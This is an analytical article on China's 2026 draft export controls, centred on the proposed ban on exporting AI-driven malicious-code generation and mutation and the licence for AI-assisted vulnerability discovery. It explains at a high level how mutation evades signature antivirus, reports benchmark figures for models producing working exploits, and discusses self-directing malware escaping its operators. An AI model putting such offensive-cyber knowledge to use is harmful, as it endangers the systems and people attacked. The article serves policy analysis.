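# China's national-security case for its 2026 draft AI export controls, and the proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology

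## The export catalogue and the draft of October 2026

The Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export ("the catalogue") lists technologies that companies may not take out of the country, or may take out only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which administers controls on technology exports, issues it jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology. On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in artificial intelligence. One of the AI technologies they would ban from export generates malicious code (software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer system) and then mutates it so that defences no longer recognise it. MOFCOM used this technology as its main example of why the AI controls serve national security.

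The proposal appears in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), or Announcement No. 48 for short. Its list is a draft and so far has not banned any exports or made them subject to licensing. However, the notice immediately required exporters to register before sending any of the 40 technologies abroad.

### What a listing means for an exporter

China bans the export of technologies that its catalogue lists as prohibited and requires a licence for those listed as restricted. Exporters don't need a licence for technologies outside the catalogue, but they must still register the contract. MOFCOM's spokesperson explained these rules in July 2025, in answers that Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025) gives in English.

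"Export" here covers any transfer of technology from inside China to abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. JETRO's *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, lists the usual forms as assigning a patent, licensing one, handing over know-how and providing technical services. A company can therefore export a technology by signing a contract and sending only documents or advice abroad.

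Getting a licence takes two steps. The exporter first asks its provincial commerce department for a letter of intent, and officials have 30 working days to decide. Once it has the letter, the exporter may sign the contract and then apply for the licence itself, which takes up to 15 more working days. The licence covers only that contract, and the exporter must apply again if the main terms change. According to JETRO, officials assess each application on six criteria, only one of which is whether the export would endanger national security. The others are trade policy, industrial export policy, China's commitments abroad, science policy and industrial technology policy. It is hard to know how strictly officials apply these rules, because MOFCOM publishes neither the applications nor the penalties.

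The catalogue's legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and the Regulations on Technology Import and Export, which define export. The legislature revised the law in December 2025, and the new text, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国对外贸易法* (2025), took effect on 1 March 2026. Trade in goods and technology is free by default, but Article 18 lists twelve grounds on which the state may prohibit or restrict a technology or take "other necessary measures". National security, the public interest and public morals come first. Later grounds include short supply at home, building up a particular domestic industry, and a final catch-all. Article 20 requires MOFCOM and other departments to draw up, adjust and publish the catalogue. It also lets them, with approval from the State Council (China's cabinet), temporarily ban or restrict a technology not yet in the catalogue.

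The catalogue's opening principles are narrower than the Foreign Trade Law's list. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives four grounds for a listing: national security, the public interest or public morality; health and the environment; other cases under Chinese laws and regulations; and treaty obligations. Building up an industry is not named, though the third ground brings in the Foreign Trade Law's longer list. A listing therefore nearly requires a reason of security, public interest or health, so finding one in an official explanation tells an outsider fairly little about the ministries' motives. The same four grounds also apply to both halves of the catalogue, so they don't explain why one technology is banned and another needs a licence.

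### The separate regime for dual-use items

China runs a second licensing system alongside this one, under the Export Control Law of 2020. It governs dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and its stated purposes are to protect national security and interests and to meet international duties such as non-proliferation. In October 2025, MOFCOM decided to use this second system to require licences for technology for mining, smelting and recycling rare earths and making magnets from them (MOFCOM, *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定*, 2025). The two systems run in parallel and do not fully coincide, according to *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun for AI companies going abroad.

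The table follows JETRO's comparison, except that the fine for breaching the catalogue comes from Article 73 of the new Foreign Trade Law, which applies where no other law or regulation sets a penalty.

| | Catalogue | Dual-use regime |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Foreign Trade Law | Export Control Law |
| What counts as an export | A transfer from inside China to abroad | The same, and also supply by Chinese citizens or organisations to foreign ones |
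| Who reviews a licence | Provincial commerce and science departments | MOFCOM, after the province forwards the application |
| Time for review | 30 working days, then 15 | 45 working days as a rule |
| Life of a licence | One contract | Up to one year for a single licence, up to three for a general one |
| Fine where illegal gains reach 500,000 yuan | One to five times the gains | Five to ten times the gains |

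If a technology could fall under both the export catalogue and the dual-use regime, the dual-use regime applies. MOFCOM's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025), which put the last revision into force, contains this rule. JETRO concludes from the notice and the Regulations that no exporter needs two licences for the same technology.

That makes the choice of regime for the October 2026 draft a little odd. A tool for attacking computer systems seems like a natural dual-use item, and the dual-use regime imposes heavier fines and defines exports more broadly. But the catalogue already has a category of technologies that nobody may export. It also falls under a law whose purposes include industrial policy, and the ministries included solar manufacturing and drug development in the same draft. The choice fits a security motive and an economic one about equally well.

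### Revisions since 2001

The two ministries first issued the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025. The 2020 revision was the first to cover AI, restricting exports of technology for personalised content recommendation and AI interactive interfaces. The interface item covered technologies such as speech recognition, microphone arrays and voice wake-up. A December 2022 draft would have narrowed it to interfaces for Chinese and minority languages, according to *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022), a notice from the American law firm Akin Gump. The ministries issued the final version of that revision on 21 December 2023. 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2024), in *因时而变*, another Han Kun review, found that it cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, with 34 deletions, 4 additions and 37 amendments. They also found that the ministries had narrowed or refined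 some of the draft's new entries on frontier technology after hearing from industry.

The July 2025 revision dropped three entries on building technology, restricted the preparation of battery cathode materials, and added several methods of extracting lithium. MOFCOM said it restricted the cathode technology because it was increasingly used in sensitive sectors. CSET took the battery additions as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in the field. Both explanations can be true, and both could also apply to the AI items, since MOFCOM's October 2026 explanation again began with growing use in sensitive sectors.

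### What Announcement No. 48 proposes

Regulators had been working on the AI part of the draft for some months. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report of 21 July that regulators led by MOFCOM were consulting AI and chip companies about tighter controls, and had spoken to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, among others, about transfers abroad. MOFCOM's spokesperson confirmed the general point on 16 October in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), saying that the ministries had heard from research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies before publishing the draft.

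The 40 proposed additions fall into three fields:

- 23 are in AI, and concern large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), computing clusters and information processing.
- 5 are in biomedicine, and concern cell and gene therapy, small nucleic acid drugs and disease-causing microorganisms.
- 12 are in solar power, and concern the making of polysilicon, wafers and cells.

The ministries would prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. The 14 are spread over all three fields, so not all of them are AI technologies. MOFCOM's examples of what it would prohibit are AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, proprietary process platforms for cell and gene therapy, and the production of perovskite and tandem solar modules. Its examples of what it would restrict are AI-assisted vulnerability discovery (finding software flaws that an attacker could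 exploit or a defender could repair), proprietary methods of finding new targets for cell and gene therapies, and the engineering of polysilicon lines that can make at least 30,000 tonnes a year.

The draft's prohibitions also vary in scope. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) explains that the ban on the therapy and drug platforms would apply only when ownership passes abroad. A Chinese company could still license such a platform to a foreign partner or use it for contract research and manufacturing. Yicai mentions no such exception for techniques that genetically modify pathogens or enhance their traits by passing them repeatedly through hosts or cultures.

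Most entries have technical thresholds. The controls do not cover products made with a listed technology, although the solar part covers some key manufacturing equipment. The draft also excludes AI technology that is already public. A range of lower-risk exports qualify for automatic licensing, a simplified procedure that MOFCOM describes as close to immediate.

### The registration duty

One part of the announcement did not wait for comments. Since 16 October 2026, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register first on MOFCOM's online platform, and the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers exports that had begun by that date and were not yet complete. According to MOFCOM's notice, an exporter must register when:

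1. it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning intellectual property;
2. it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
3. the owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity;
4. MOFCOM expressly requires registration in some other case.

The third trigger reaches takeovers. A foreign buyer of a Chinese AI start-up could set it off without a single file leaving the country.

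The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. MOFCOM says it requires registration to learn how much demand there is for such exports and to guard against possible risks, and it cites Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the legal basis. The body of the notice names no penalty, but Article 73 of the law punishes failure to carry out "necessary measures" under Article 18 on the same scale as an unlicensed export. The natural reading seems to be that registration is such a measure, in which case ignoring it could cost far more than the 50,000 yuan maximum fine for an ordinary unregistered contract.

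The notice requires registration rather than a licence, and nothing in it lets officials refuse a registration. Until the final catalogue takes effect, a company exporting malicious-code technology would therefore only have to register, as far as the catalogue is concerned, though other laws may well stop the export. Article 20 allowed the ministries to ban the technology immediately, with the State Council's approval, but they did not. Perhaps they saw little to gain, since few companies would sell such technology openly. Still, a government that feared an imminent outflow would probably have imposed the immediate ban.

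At least one company is complying. On 23 October MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a report by the small AI news site Token Runner. The open-source registration is notable because the exemption for public technology covers technology that is already public, not new releases.

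### Where the draft stands

The public had until 15 November 2026 to comment on the scope of the list, the thresholds, the control policies and the simplified procedures. Token Runner found no amended or final catalogue on MOFCOM's pages on 28 October, and on 2 November China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), an article for foreign businesses, still described the controls as proposed. By early December there were no reports that a final or amended version had been issued, or that the ministries had published the comments they received.

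Three weeks of silence after the deadline means little. In the 2025 round, the comment period ran from 2 January to 1 February, according to CISTEC (2025), the Japanese centre for trade-control information. The final text followed on 15 July, five and a half months after comments closed. The previous round took almost eleven months. At the same pace, the new catalogue would appear between late April and early October 2027. Two cases are too few for a reliable forecast, and the current draft, unlike those two, comes with a registration duty that ends only when the final version takes effect.

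## The ministry's argument, step by step

MOFCOM published its reasons on 16 October 2026 as a spokesperson's answers to eight questions. Only one of the eight concerns why the ministries chose the AI technologies. The spokesperson gave two reasons in reply, security and openness, and the openness part mostly describes what the ministries would leave uncontrolled or license quickly. So the security case for all 23 AI entries comes down to four sentences. Put closely into English from MOFCOM's Chinese text, and numbered, they are:

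1. AI gives rise to many risks, some inherent in the technology and some derived from it, and countries all over the world are paying close attention to them.
2. Attackers can use technologies such as "autonomously AI-driven" generation and mutation of malicious code against sensitive systems, including critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, or to get round national security defences.
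3. If non-state actors or malicious entities obtained these technologies, they could harm national security and the common security of humanity.
4. The Chinese government applies necessary controls to these technologies in order to hold a firm line on security, prevent misuse, keep AI under human control at all times and advance the international governance of AI.

There is no "therefore" in the Chinese. The reader has to supply it, along with several other steps.

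### What the four sentences claim

The line about worldwide concern over AI adds little to the argument, which reads just as well without it. Governments can worry for bad reasons, and many of the AI risks they worry about, such as job losses or fake videos, have nothing to do with exports. The line is probably there for tone, since a ban looks less like a Chinese initiative if everyone is worried. In another answer, the spokesperson likewise said that all major economies control such exports to some degree. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency AFP, quoted the line about worldwide concern to foreign readers. Xinhua, China's state news agency, left it out of its account of MOFCOM's answers that night.

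The claim about attacks is close to true by definition, since a technology for writing attack software can help in an attack. The ministry adds a list of targets and a reason to care about mutation, since many defensive programs recognise malware by comparing it with known samples. The spokesperson didn't claim that anyone had used the technology against a Chinese system, or that AI writes attack software better than human programmers do.

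Surprisingly, the spokesperson named non-state actors and "malicious entities" as the threat but left out foreign states, although state hackers are probably the most likely group to attack another country's defence industry and core government networks. "Entity" could perhaps include a foreign agency, but in Chinese trade rules it usually means a company or other organisation. Diplomatic caution may fully explain the omission. The spokesperson also described the revision as routine and said that it "does not target any specific country, region or entity", in China Daily's English wording (*Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026). Naming states as likely attackers would have been hard to reconcile with that statement.

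It is also unclear whose security the ministry means. Chinese nouns don't mark the plural, so the phrase for "national security" can mean China's own or that of nations in general. Under the first reading, the ban is self-defence against Chinese tools being used on Chinese networks, while under the second it is a non-proliferation measure, like a refusal to sell missile parts. The words about the common security of humanity suggest that the ministry wants both, but the two aims call for different policies. An export ban doesn't touch criminals inside China, who should worry the government at least as much if it wants to protect its own networks. Preventing proliferation requires other suppliers to adopt similar rules, or buyers will go to them.

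The spokesperson cited no incident, figure or country. The answers on biomedicine and solar power contain no evidence of harm either. For AI, MOFCOM could have cited work by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI for misuse, including malware generation, and for malfunctions such as faulty code. It warned that coding models could enable autonomous attacks on a wide scale, which is nearly the same as MOFCOM's claim. Citing this work would have been awkward, though, because the models were Chinese and already public, and the draft doesn't cover public technology.

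### "Sensitive systems" and "autonomously driven"

In the Chinese text, the "sensitive systems" are the targets of attacks that misuse malicious-code technology. English coverage made this easy to misread. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the ministry partly wanted to stop people from misusing AI, citing "systems capable of autonomously generating and modifying malicious software" as an example. The summary is fair, but "systems" here means the AI that writes the malware. A reader who compares it with a translation of the Chinese could wrongly conclude that the ministry fears the misuse of sensitive systems.

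A later rewrite in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026), made things worse by dropping so many words that it described the export controls themselves as "capable of autonomously generating and modifying malicious software".

The ministries would also ban the export of AI agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence and critical information infrastructure, according to Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. These agents would work within critical information infrastructure, whereas the AI in the draft's malicious-code example would attack it.

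The spokesperson also described the malicious-code technology as "AI-driven" (人工智能驱动的) in the answer on the scope of the list, but as "autonomously AI-driven" (人工智能自主驱动) in the answer on AI. The difference can't be one outlet's typing error, because the financial news service Yicai published MOFCOM's AI answer separately with the same extra word. Xinhua used "AI-driven" throughout, perhaps because an editor there made the wording consistent.

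The spokesperson's word "autonomously" could matter a good deal. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for malware, tests it by hand, and asks for a disguised version when an antivirus program catches it. That is AI-driven on a loose reading, but hardly autonomous. Autonomy would seem to require a system that writes, tests and alters the code by itself, without anyone approving each step. The entry in the final catalogue, not the spokesperson's wording, will settle the legal question. But "autonomously" is the only hint in the ministry's argument of why malware should raise a problem of human control.

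### How civilian the infrastructure is

The ministry's term for the infrastructure at risk of attack is 国家关键信息基础设施, literally "national critical information infrastructure". Some English accounts of the draft say the ministry is worried about attacks on "civilian infrastructure", but the Chinese text contains no word for "civilian". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) uses a closer translation, "key national information infrastructure", when describing the entry on agents.

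It is unclear who first wrote "civilian". AsiaOne shortened the term to "critical infrastructure", and The News International shortened it again to "infrastructure". With the qualifiers gone, a writer who knew that the defence industry was also on the list might well have added "civilian" to mark the contrast, though this is a guess.

The term has a legal definition, in Article 2 of the Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure, which the State Council issued in 2021. It covers important network facilities and information systems whose destruction, failure or loss of data could seriously endanger national security, the economy, people's livelihoods or the public interest. The article names eight sectors:

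- public communications and information services
- energy
- transport
- water
- finance
- public services
- e-government
- the defence science and technology industry

It also covers other systems that would do comparable damage. Each sector's regulators decide which systems qualify and notify the operators. The Central Military Commission makes separate rules for military networks.

Most critical information infrastructure is civilian in the ordinary sense. Seven of the eight named sectors are not military, and a power company's control network or a bank's payment system could qualify. Calling it "civilian infrastructure" therefore has some basis, but the phrase leaves out the defence industry and the requirement that failure would do serious damage. It also covers physical structures such as dams, when only the networks and systems that run a dam can qualify. More seriously, "civilian infrastructure"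 is a term associated with the laws of war, which protect civilian objects from attack. MOFCOM did not appeal to those laws, and its own list includes arms makers and government offices alongside the power grid.

MOFCOM's list of targets also overlaps with itself. The definition's eight sectors already include the defence industry and e-government, but the spokesperson named the defence industry and core government systems again. The repetition may be for emphasis, or it may be meant to cover systems that no regulator has designated as critical.

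### The steps the ministry left out

The four sentences don't show that China should ban exporting AI that writes malware, even if they are all true and dangerous people could do great harm with it. The ban would also have to keep the technology away from at least some of those people, and the spokesperson didn't explain how it would.

A criminal group has little reason to sign a technology contract with a Chinese company and submit it to a provincial commerce department for review. It can steal the technology, find it in published code, build it with a general-purpose model or hire someone who knows how. An export ban binds companies and institutes that obey the law, so it works only where the technology would otherwise have come from them. For example, a security firm might sell an attack tool to a foreign broker without asking who the final customer is, or a foreign buyer might take over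 a start-up that has built one. A ban would close off both routes. How much that helps depends on how many attackers rely on them, which the ministry didn't discuss.

The ban would partly overlap with Article 285 of China's Criminal Law, which already makes it a crime, in serious cases, to supply programs or tools made for breaking into computer systems. The ministry's best reply is that the catalogue also covers know-how and services, so the ban would apply to a research team that taught a foreign partner how to build such tools without handing over any software. This would add modestly to existing law, but the spokesperson didn't mention it.

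The danger the ministry describes also comes from particular recipients. On its own, this would support a licence, which lets officials check each buyer and refuse the bad ones. A ban also excludes friendly governments and reputable security companies. To justify that, the ministry would have to add that malicious-code technology leaks so easily between holders that no buyer is safe, or that it has no legitimate use abroad. Either claim is defensible. The ministries may well have had similar reasoning in mind, since they propose a licence for vulnerability discovery, which defenders need every day.

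The argument also depends on China being an important supplier. If attackers could get equally good technology elsewhere, a ban would mainly reduce Chinese exporters' sales. AsiaOne reported that American companies were still in the lead, and that Beijing worried that frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos could speed up cyberattacks. A ban on Chinese exports would not restrict American models. But AsiaOne also reported that Chinese companies were trying to build their own versions of Mythos, and that Chinese models had been gaining users abroad because they were cheap and improving. This suggests that China is a middling source of such technology today and could be a major one soon, so a ban makes more sense as a precaution than as a response to China's current role. The spokesperson did not discuss China's current or future importance as a supplier.

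The weakest part of the ministry's argument is the aim of keeping AI under human control. Preventing misuse, another aim in the fourth sentence, follows naturally from the earlier sentences, but human control doesn't, because a criminal who uses AI to write malware is a human controlling the AI. This is why misuse and loss of control are usually separate worries. Misuse means that a person directs the system to a bad end, while loss of control means that the system acts in ways that nobody directed or can stop.

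One way to connect misuse with loss of control is through the word "autonomously". Malicious code that rewrites itself and chooses its own next target could escape the control of the people who launched it. That would be a good reason to single out this technology, but it would be a reason to restrict building and running such systems anywhere, including in China, and the catalogue regulates only transfers abroad. Xinhua's version also lacks this connection, because it drops "autonomously" while keeping the line about human control.

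The other connection depends on two meanings of 失控, "loss of control". The word can describe an AI system that escapes its operators, or a technology that escapes supervision by spreading to people who shouldn't have it. In the answer on the background to the revision, the spokesperson said that China wanted to guard against AI, biomedicine and solar technology "getting out of control" and spreading improperly. The word must have the second meaning there, because a method for making solar cells cannot escape its operators. Using one word for both meanings makes the ministry's conclusion sound stronger than it is. Export rules help with control in the second sense, because they keep a technology where the authorities can watch it. They do much less for control in the first sense, which is what "AI under human control" normally means.

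Of the ministry's stated aims, international governance gets the least support. Chan's English version of the sentence ends at human control and omits this aim. A government that acts alone can advance common rules by setting an example, and the spokesperson also said that China wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and getting out of control. But the ministry did not explain how a Chinese ban would lead to a shared one. Its only concrete offer was easier exports for capacity-building and technology-sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, and it did not ask members to ban anything in return.

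### The reasons for pathogens and solar power

The answers on biomedicine and solar power also open with security, but the reasoning is thinner. The table sets the three side by side.

| | Malicious code | Pathogen technology | Solar technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Attacks on sensitive systems, evasion of defences | Unspecified, but bears directly on human health and national biosecurity | Unspecified security risks from exports, said to be rising |
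| Who would cause it | Non-state actors or malicious entities | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Whom the control protects | The nation and humanity | The nation and humanity | The nation's "security and interests" |
| Proposed treatment | Prohibited | Prohibited | Some prohibited, some restricted |

The ministry offers little argument for the pathogen ban. It says that the technology bears directly on health and biosecurity, and calls the ban an institutional barrier and an objective need. Most readers can easily imagine how a dangerous pathogen could be misused. CSET's translation of the catalogue also shows that health is itself a ground for listing a technology, so the ministry could have justified this entry without mentioning national security.

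The spokesperson gave a different kind of reason for solar technology, saying that it was finding more uses in spaceflight, defence, uncrewed equipment and high-security infrastructure, and that the security risks of exporting it were therefore rising. Here "sensitive" describes the customers. If the ministry has a worry, it is presumably that foreign armed forces and space programmes would get better solar cells. MOFCOM gave almost the same reason for battery cathodes in 2025. *New Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export published* (Zhong, 2025) describes the customers in that case as "sensitive and strategic sectors". The same argument could be made for most advanced technologies, and steel and optical glass have military customers too.

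Of these arguments, the malicious-code passage is the ministry's best, because only it identifies a harmful act, a victim and a wrongdoer. That could be why the spokesperson chose this example, out of 23, to represent the AI entries. The choice is fair enough as rhetoric, but the reasoning is specific to one technology. Only the phrase "technologies such as" extends it to the other 22, which include a method for designing stacked AI chips that is not a tool for attacking government networks. The solar formula would be a more honest fit for an entry like that.

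The solar answer also includes the word "interests," which has no counterpart in the AI answer. The ministry presented its AI controls purely as a matter of safety, but left room for an economic motive for solar power.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of the language in the ministry's conclusion is at least three years old. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, called for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised criminal groups. MOFCOM used the same Chinese expression for misuse, 滥用恶用, in 2026. The repetition is hard to notice in English because the official version of the Initiative translates the expression as "misuse and malicious use", while Chan translates it as "misuse and abuse". MOFCOM also named the same three groups, all non-state actors, which suggests that it omitted foreign states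 more from habit than from a judgement about who attacks Chinese networks.

The aim of ensuring that AI always remains under human control also comes word for word from the Initiative. But in 2023 China asked developers to achieve it by making their systems easier to explain and predict and their data more accurate. Those measures could plausibly keep a system under control. MOFCOM attached the same aim to an export rule, which places no requirements on how anyone builds AI. In the same Initiative, China opposed the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers to development. The ministry would no doubt reply that a narrow ban on malware technology is not such a barrier.

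Bodies under China's internet regulator then turned these themes into a technical scheme, the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and updated as version 2.0 in September 2025. Version 2.0 sorts AI risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its application, and those derived from its application, such as effects on society. MOFCOM's phrase "inherent and derived" risks comes from the first and third classes. But the 2024 version puts the generation of malicious code among the risks of application. Read literally, the spokesperson's opening sentence therefore leaves out the risk that the next sentence describes, though the spokesperson was probably speaking loosely.

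Version 2.0 also has a new principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. It uses 失控 (loss of control) both for AI that escapes human direction and for knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons that AI could put within anyone's reach. MOFCOM's answers use the term in the same two senses, so the ministry didn't invent the double meaning. Export controls have dealt with the spread of dangerous knowledge for decades, and malicious-code technology fits that category well. The argument would have been shorter and better if the spokesperson had said only that the ban would stop dangerous know-how from spreading.

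Safety testing in China seems to have changed more slowly than the vocabulary. A report summarised in AI Safety in China found that foreign safety tests tended to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focused more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's work on coding models was a step towards the foreign approach.

By 2026 the same themes appeared in Chinese law and diplomacy. A new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening risk prevention and security supervision. It is unrelated to Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, on which the catalogue rests. China and the United States had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents in advanced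 AI, according to AsiaOne. "Human control" has yet another meaning in the nuclear agreement, which is that a person rather than a machine decides whether to launch.

None of these texts puts much pressure on companies. The Initiative is a diplomatic statement, the Framework is guidance, and the new Article 20 contains no detailed compliance obligations, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. By contrast, companies that violated an entry in the export catalogue would face fines.

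## What the malicious-code and vulnerability entries would cover

Each catalogue entry has a name, a code and usually control points (控制要点), which set out how much of the named technology the entry covers. For the October 2026 draft, these details are in Annex 1 to Announcement No. 48. MOFCOM calls the prohibited cyber technology "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology" (人工智能驱动的恶意代码生成与变异技术) and the restricted one "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology" (人工智能辅助漏洞挖掘技术).

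*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, and Token Runner's report both describe the AI part of the annex in some detail, including numerical thresholds for models, agents and computing clusters. Neither gives a code, a control point or a number for the two cyber entries, though the annex may still contain them. The table puts the cyber entries beside the AI entries most likely to overlap with them. Codes ending in J are for prohibited technologies and codes ending in X are for restricted ones.

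| Technology | Code | Proposed treatment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Not reported | Prohibited | Not reported |
| AI-assisted vulnerability discovery | Not reported | Restricted | Not reported |
| Agents specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, the defence industry, core government work and similar settings | Not reported | Prohibited | Performance at the level set for 266505X |
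| Advanced agents | 266505X | Restricted | Several alternatives, such as breaking a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and completing 90% of them |
| The largest or most capable models | 266504X | Restricted | Any one of: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, a place in the world's top ten |

Most of the 40 entries have technical thresholds, so a few presumably have none. Malicious code may well be one of these, because it is hard to say what officials would measure. Earlier revisions contain both kinds of entry. In 2020 the two ministries limited a ban on map-making technology to images of Chinese terrain at a scale of 1:100,000 or more detailed. In the same revision, they banned spacecraft control technology used to encrypt the radio links of China's own satellites and rockets, without setting a numerical threshold.

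In the names of the cyber entries, AI "drives" the prohibited technology but only "assists" the restricted one. The licence requirement therefore seems to cover tools in which a human analyst does most of the work, while the ban seems to apply only when the AI does more. The phrase "generation and mutation" could mean two technologies or a single technology that does both. On the second reading, the ban would not cover a system that writes malware but never alters it.

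### How mutation defeats signatures

Mutation changes a malicious program's form but not what it does. This helps attackers because many antivirus products rely on signatures, which are distinctive patterns that the antivirus maker takes from captured samples and sends to its customers' computers. The product then looks for these patterns in the files it checks. This works well against exact copies, but the maker needs a sample first. Once mutation has removed the pattern, the old signature no longer matches, and the maker has to capture a new sample and produce a new signature.

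The Chinese antivirus company Antiy (2026) updated its virus database 84 times between 18 and 24 April 2026, adding 36 new families of malware, 6,779 new variants and 19,902 detection rules. Most of the work went into new versions of malware rather than new kinds. The figures don't show how many of the variants involved AI. Many probably did not, since virus writers have had programs that alter their own code since about 1990.

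Those older programs mostly worked through a fixed set of changes, which defenders could study. A language model can rewrite a program more freely, so its versions should have less in common. But mutated malware still has to carry out actions such as stealing passwords or locking files, and security products that monitor how programs behave can detect it when it does. Because mutation defeats only one layer of defence, getting round "national security defences", as the ministry fears, would usually take more.

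### The ban and the licence

AI tools for finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, as Antipov noted in *Великая китайская нейростена* (2026), an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab. Defenders may well gain more, because they have the source code, they can search it before releasing a product, and one patch protects every customer who installs it. Attackers gain most where customers are slow to install patches.

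This is a good reason to license vulnerability discovery rather than ban it, because a ban would cut Chinese security companies off from foreign software makers who want to fix their products. It is a weaker reason for refusing all licences for malicious-code technology, which also has defensive uses. Antivirus companies alter known malware to test whether their products still detect it, and security teams use imitation malware in drills. MOFCOM's spokesperson didn't mention vulnerability discovery in the answer on AI security, so the ministry has not publicly explained why it treats the two technologies differently.

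The entries' names also leave unclear whether either covers exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. In many attacks, the exploit comes between finding the flaw and running the malware that does the damage. The restricted entry uses the term 漏洞挖掘, which means finding flaws. Neither name includes 漏洞利用, the usual term for exploiting them. A system that turns flaws into working exploits could therefore be banned from export as malicious-code technology, need a licence as part of vulnerability discovery, or fall outside both entries.

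AI models are getting good at exploitation, so the ministries would do well to add it to the control points if it isn't already there. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports tests that Anthropic ran on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu). GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview.

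### China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities

China already limits what people may do with the security flaws they find. In July 2021, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (网络产品安全漏洞管理规定), which took effect that September. A company that provides a network product, whether hardware or software, must report any security flaw in the product to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it.

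Article 9 of the Regulations generally requires anyone who finds or collects flaws to wait until the product's provider has a remedy before publishing them. They may not publish or supply tools made specifically to exploit flaws for harmful purposes. They also may not disclose an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person other than the provider. For example, a researcher in Shanghai who finds an unpublished flaw in Windows may report it to Microsoft, but not to a foreign security company or government agency.

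Even with the exception, providers face pressure to tell the Chinese government about flaws. In November 2021 Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, to the American foundation that maintains it. The Regulations allowed this, but according to Chinese press reports, the industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

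The 2021 rules cover information about particular flaws, while the draft entry covers the method of finding them. A Chinese company currently may not send a foreign client a list of unpublished flaws in other companies' products, but the 2021 rules don't stop it from selling the client technology that can find those flaws. The new licence requirement would narrow that gap, which may be the best argument for the requirement, although MOFCOM didn't make that argument.

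Foreign governments may find the argument less reassuring. Two days is often too short to write and distribute a patch, so under the rules Chinese officials learn of flaws while attackers could still use them. Licensing the technology used to find flaws would help protect that advantage too.

### Licensing an attack-simulation tool abroad

Suppose a Chinese security company wants to license a tool to a bank in Singapore. The tool simulates attacks on the bank's network to test whether its defences detect them. Licensing technology abroad counts as exporting it, so whether the draft controls would allow the deal depends on what the tool contains.

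Some of these tools replay a fixed library of known attacks and don't use AI to generate anything, so neither entry seems to apply to them. If the tool uses AI to look for new flaws in the bank's software, the company would probably need a licence, unless the tool counts as a finished product. But if the tool uses AI to write new malware for each exercise and alter it until the defences miss it, its function matches the name of the prohibited technology almost word for word. The bank's good intentions wouldn't exempt it, and MOFCOM has announced no licensing exception like the one for gene-therapy platforms.

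The company could argue that its code isn't malicious, since it only imitates an attack and does no damage. Whether this would work is unclear from the entry's name alone. It might if the entry defines malicious code by the harm it does, but it probably wouldn't if the entry also covers code that a customer could easily make harmful.

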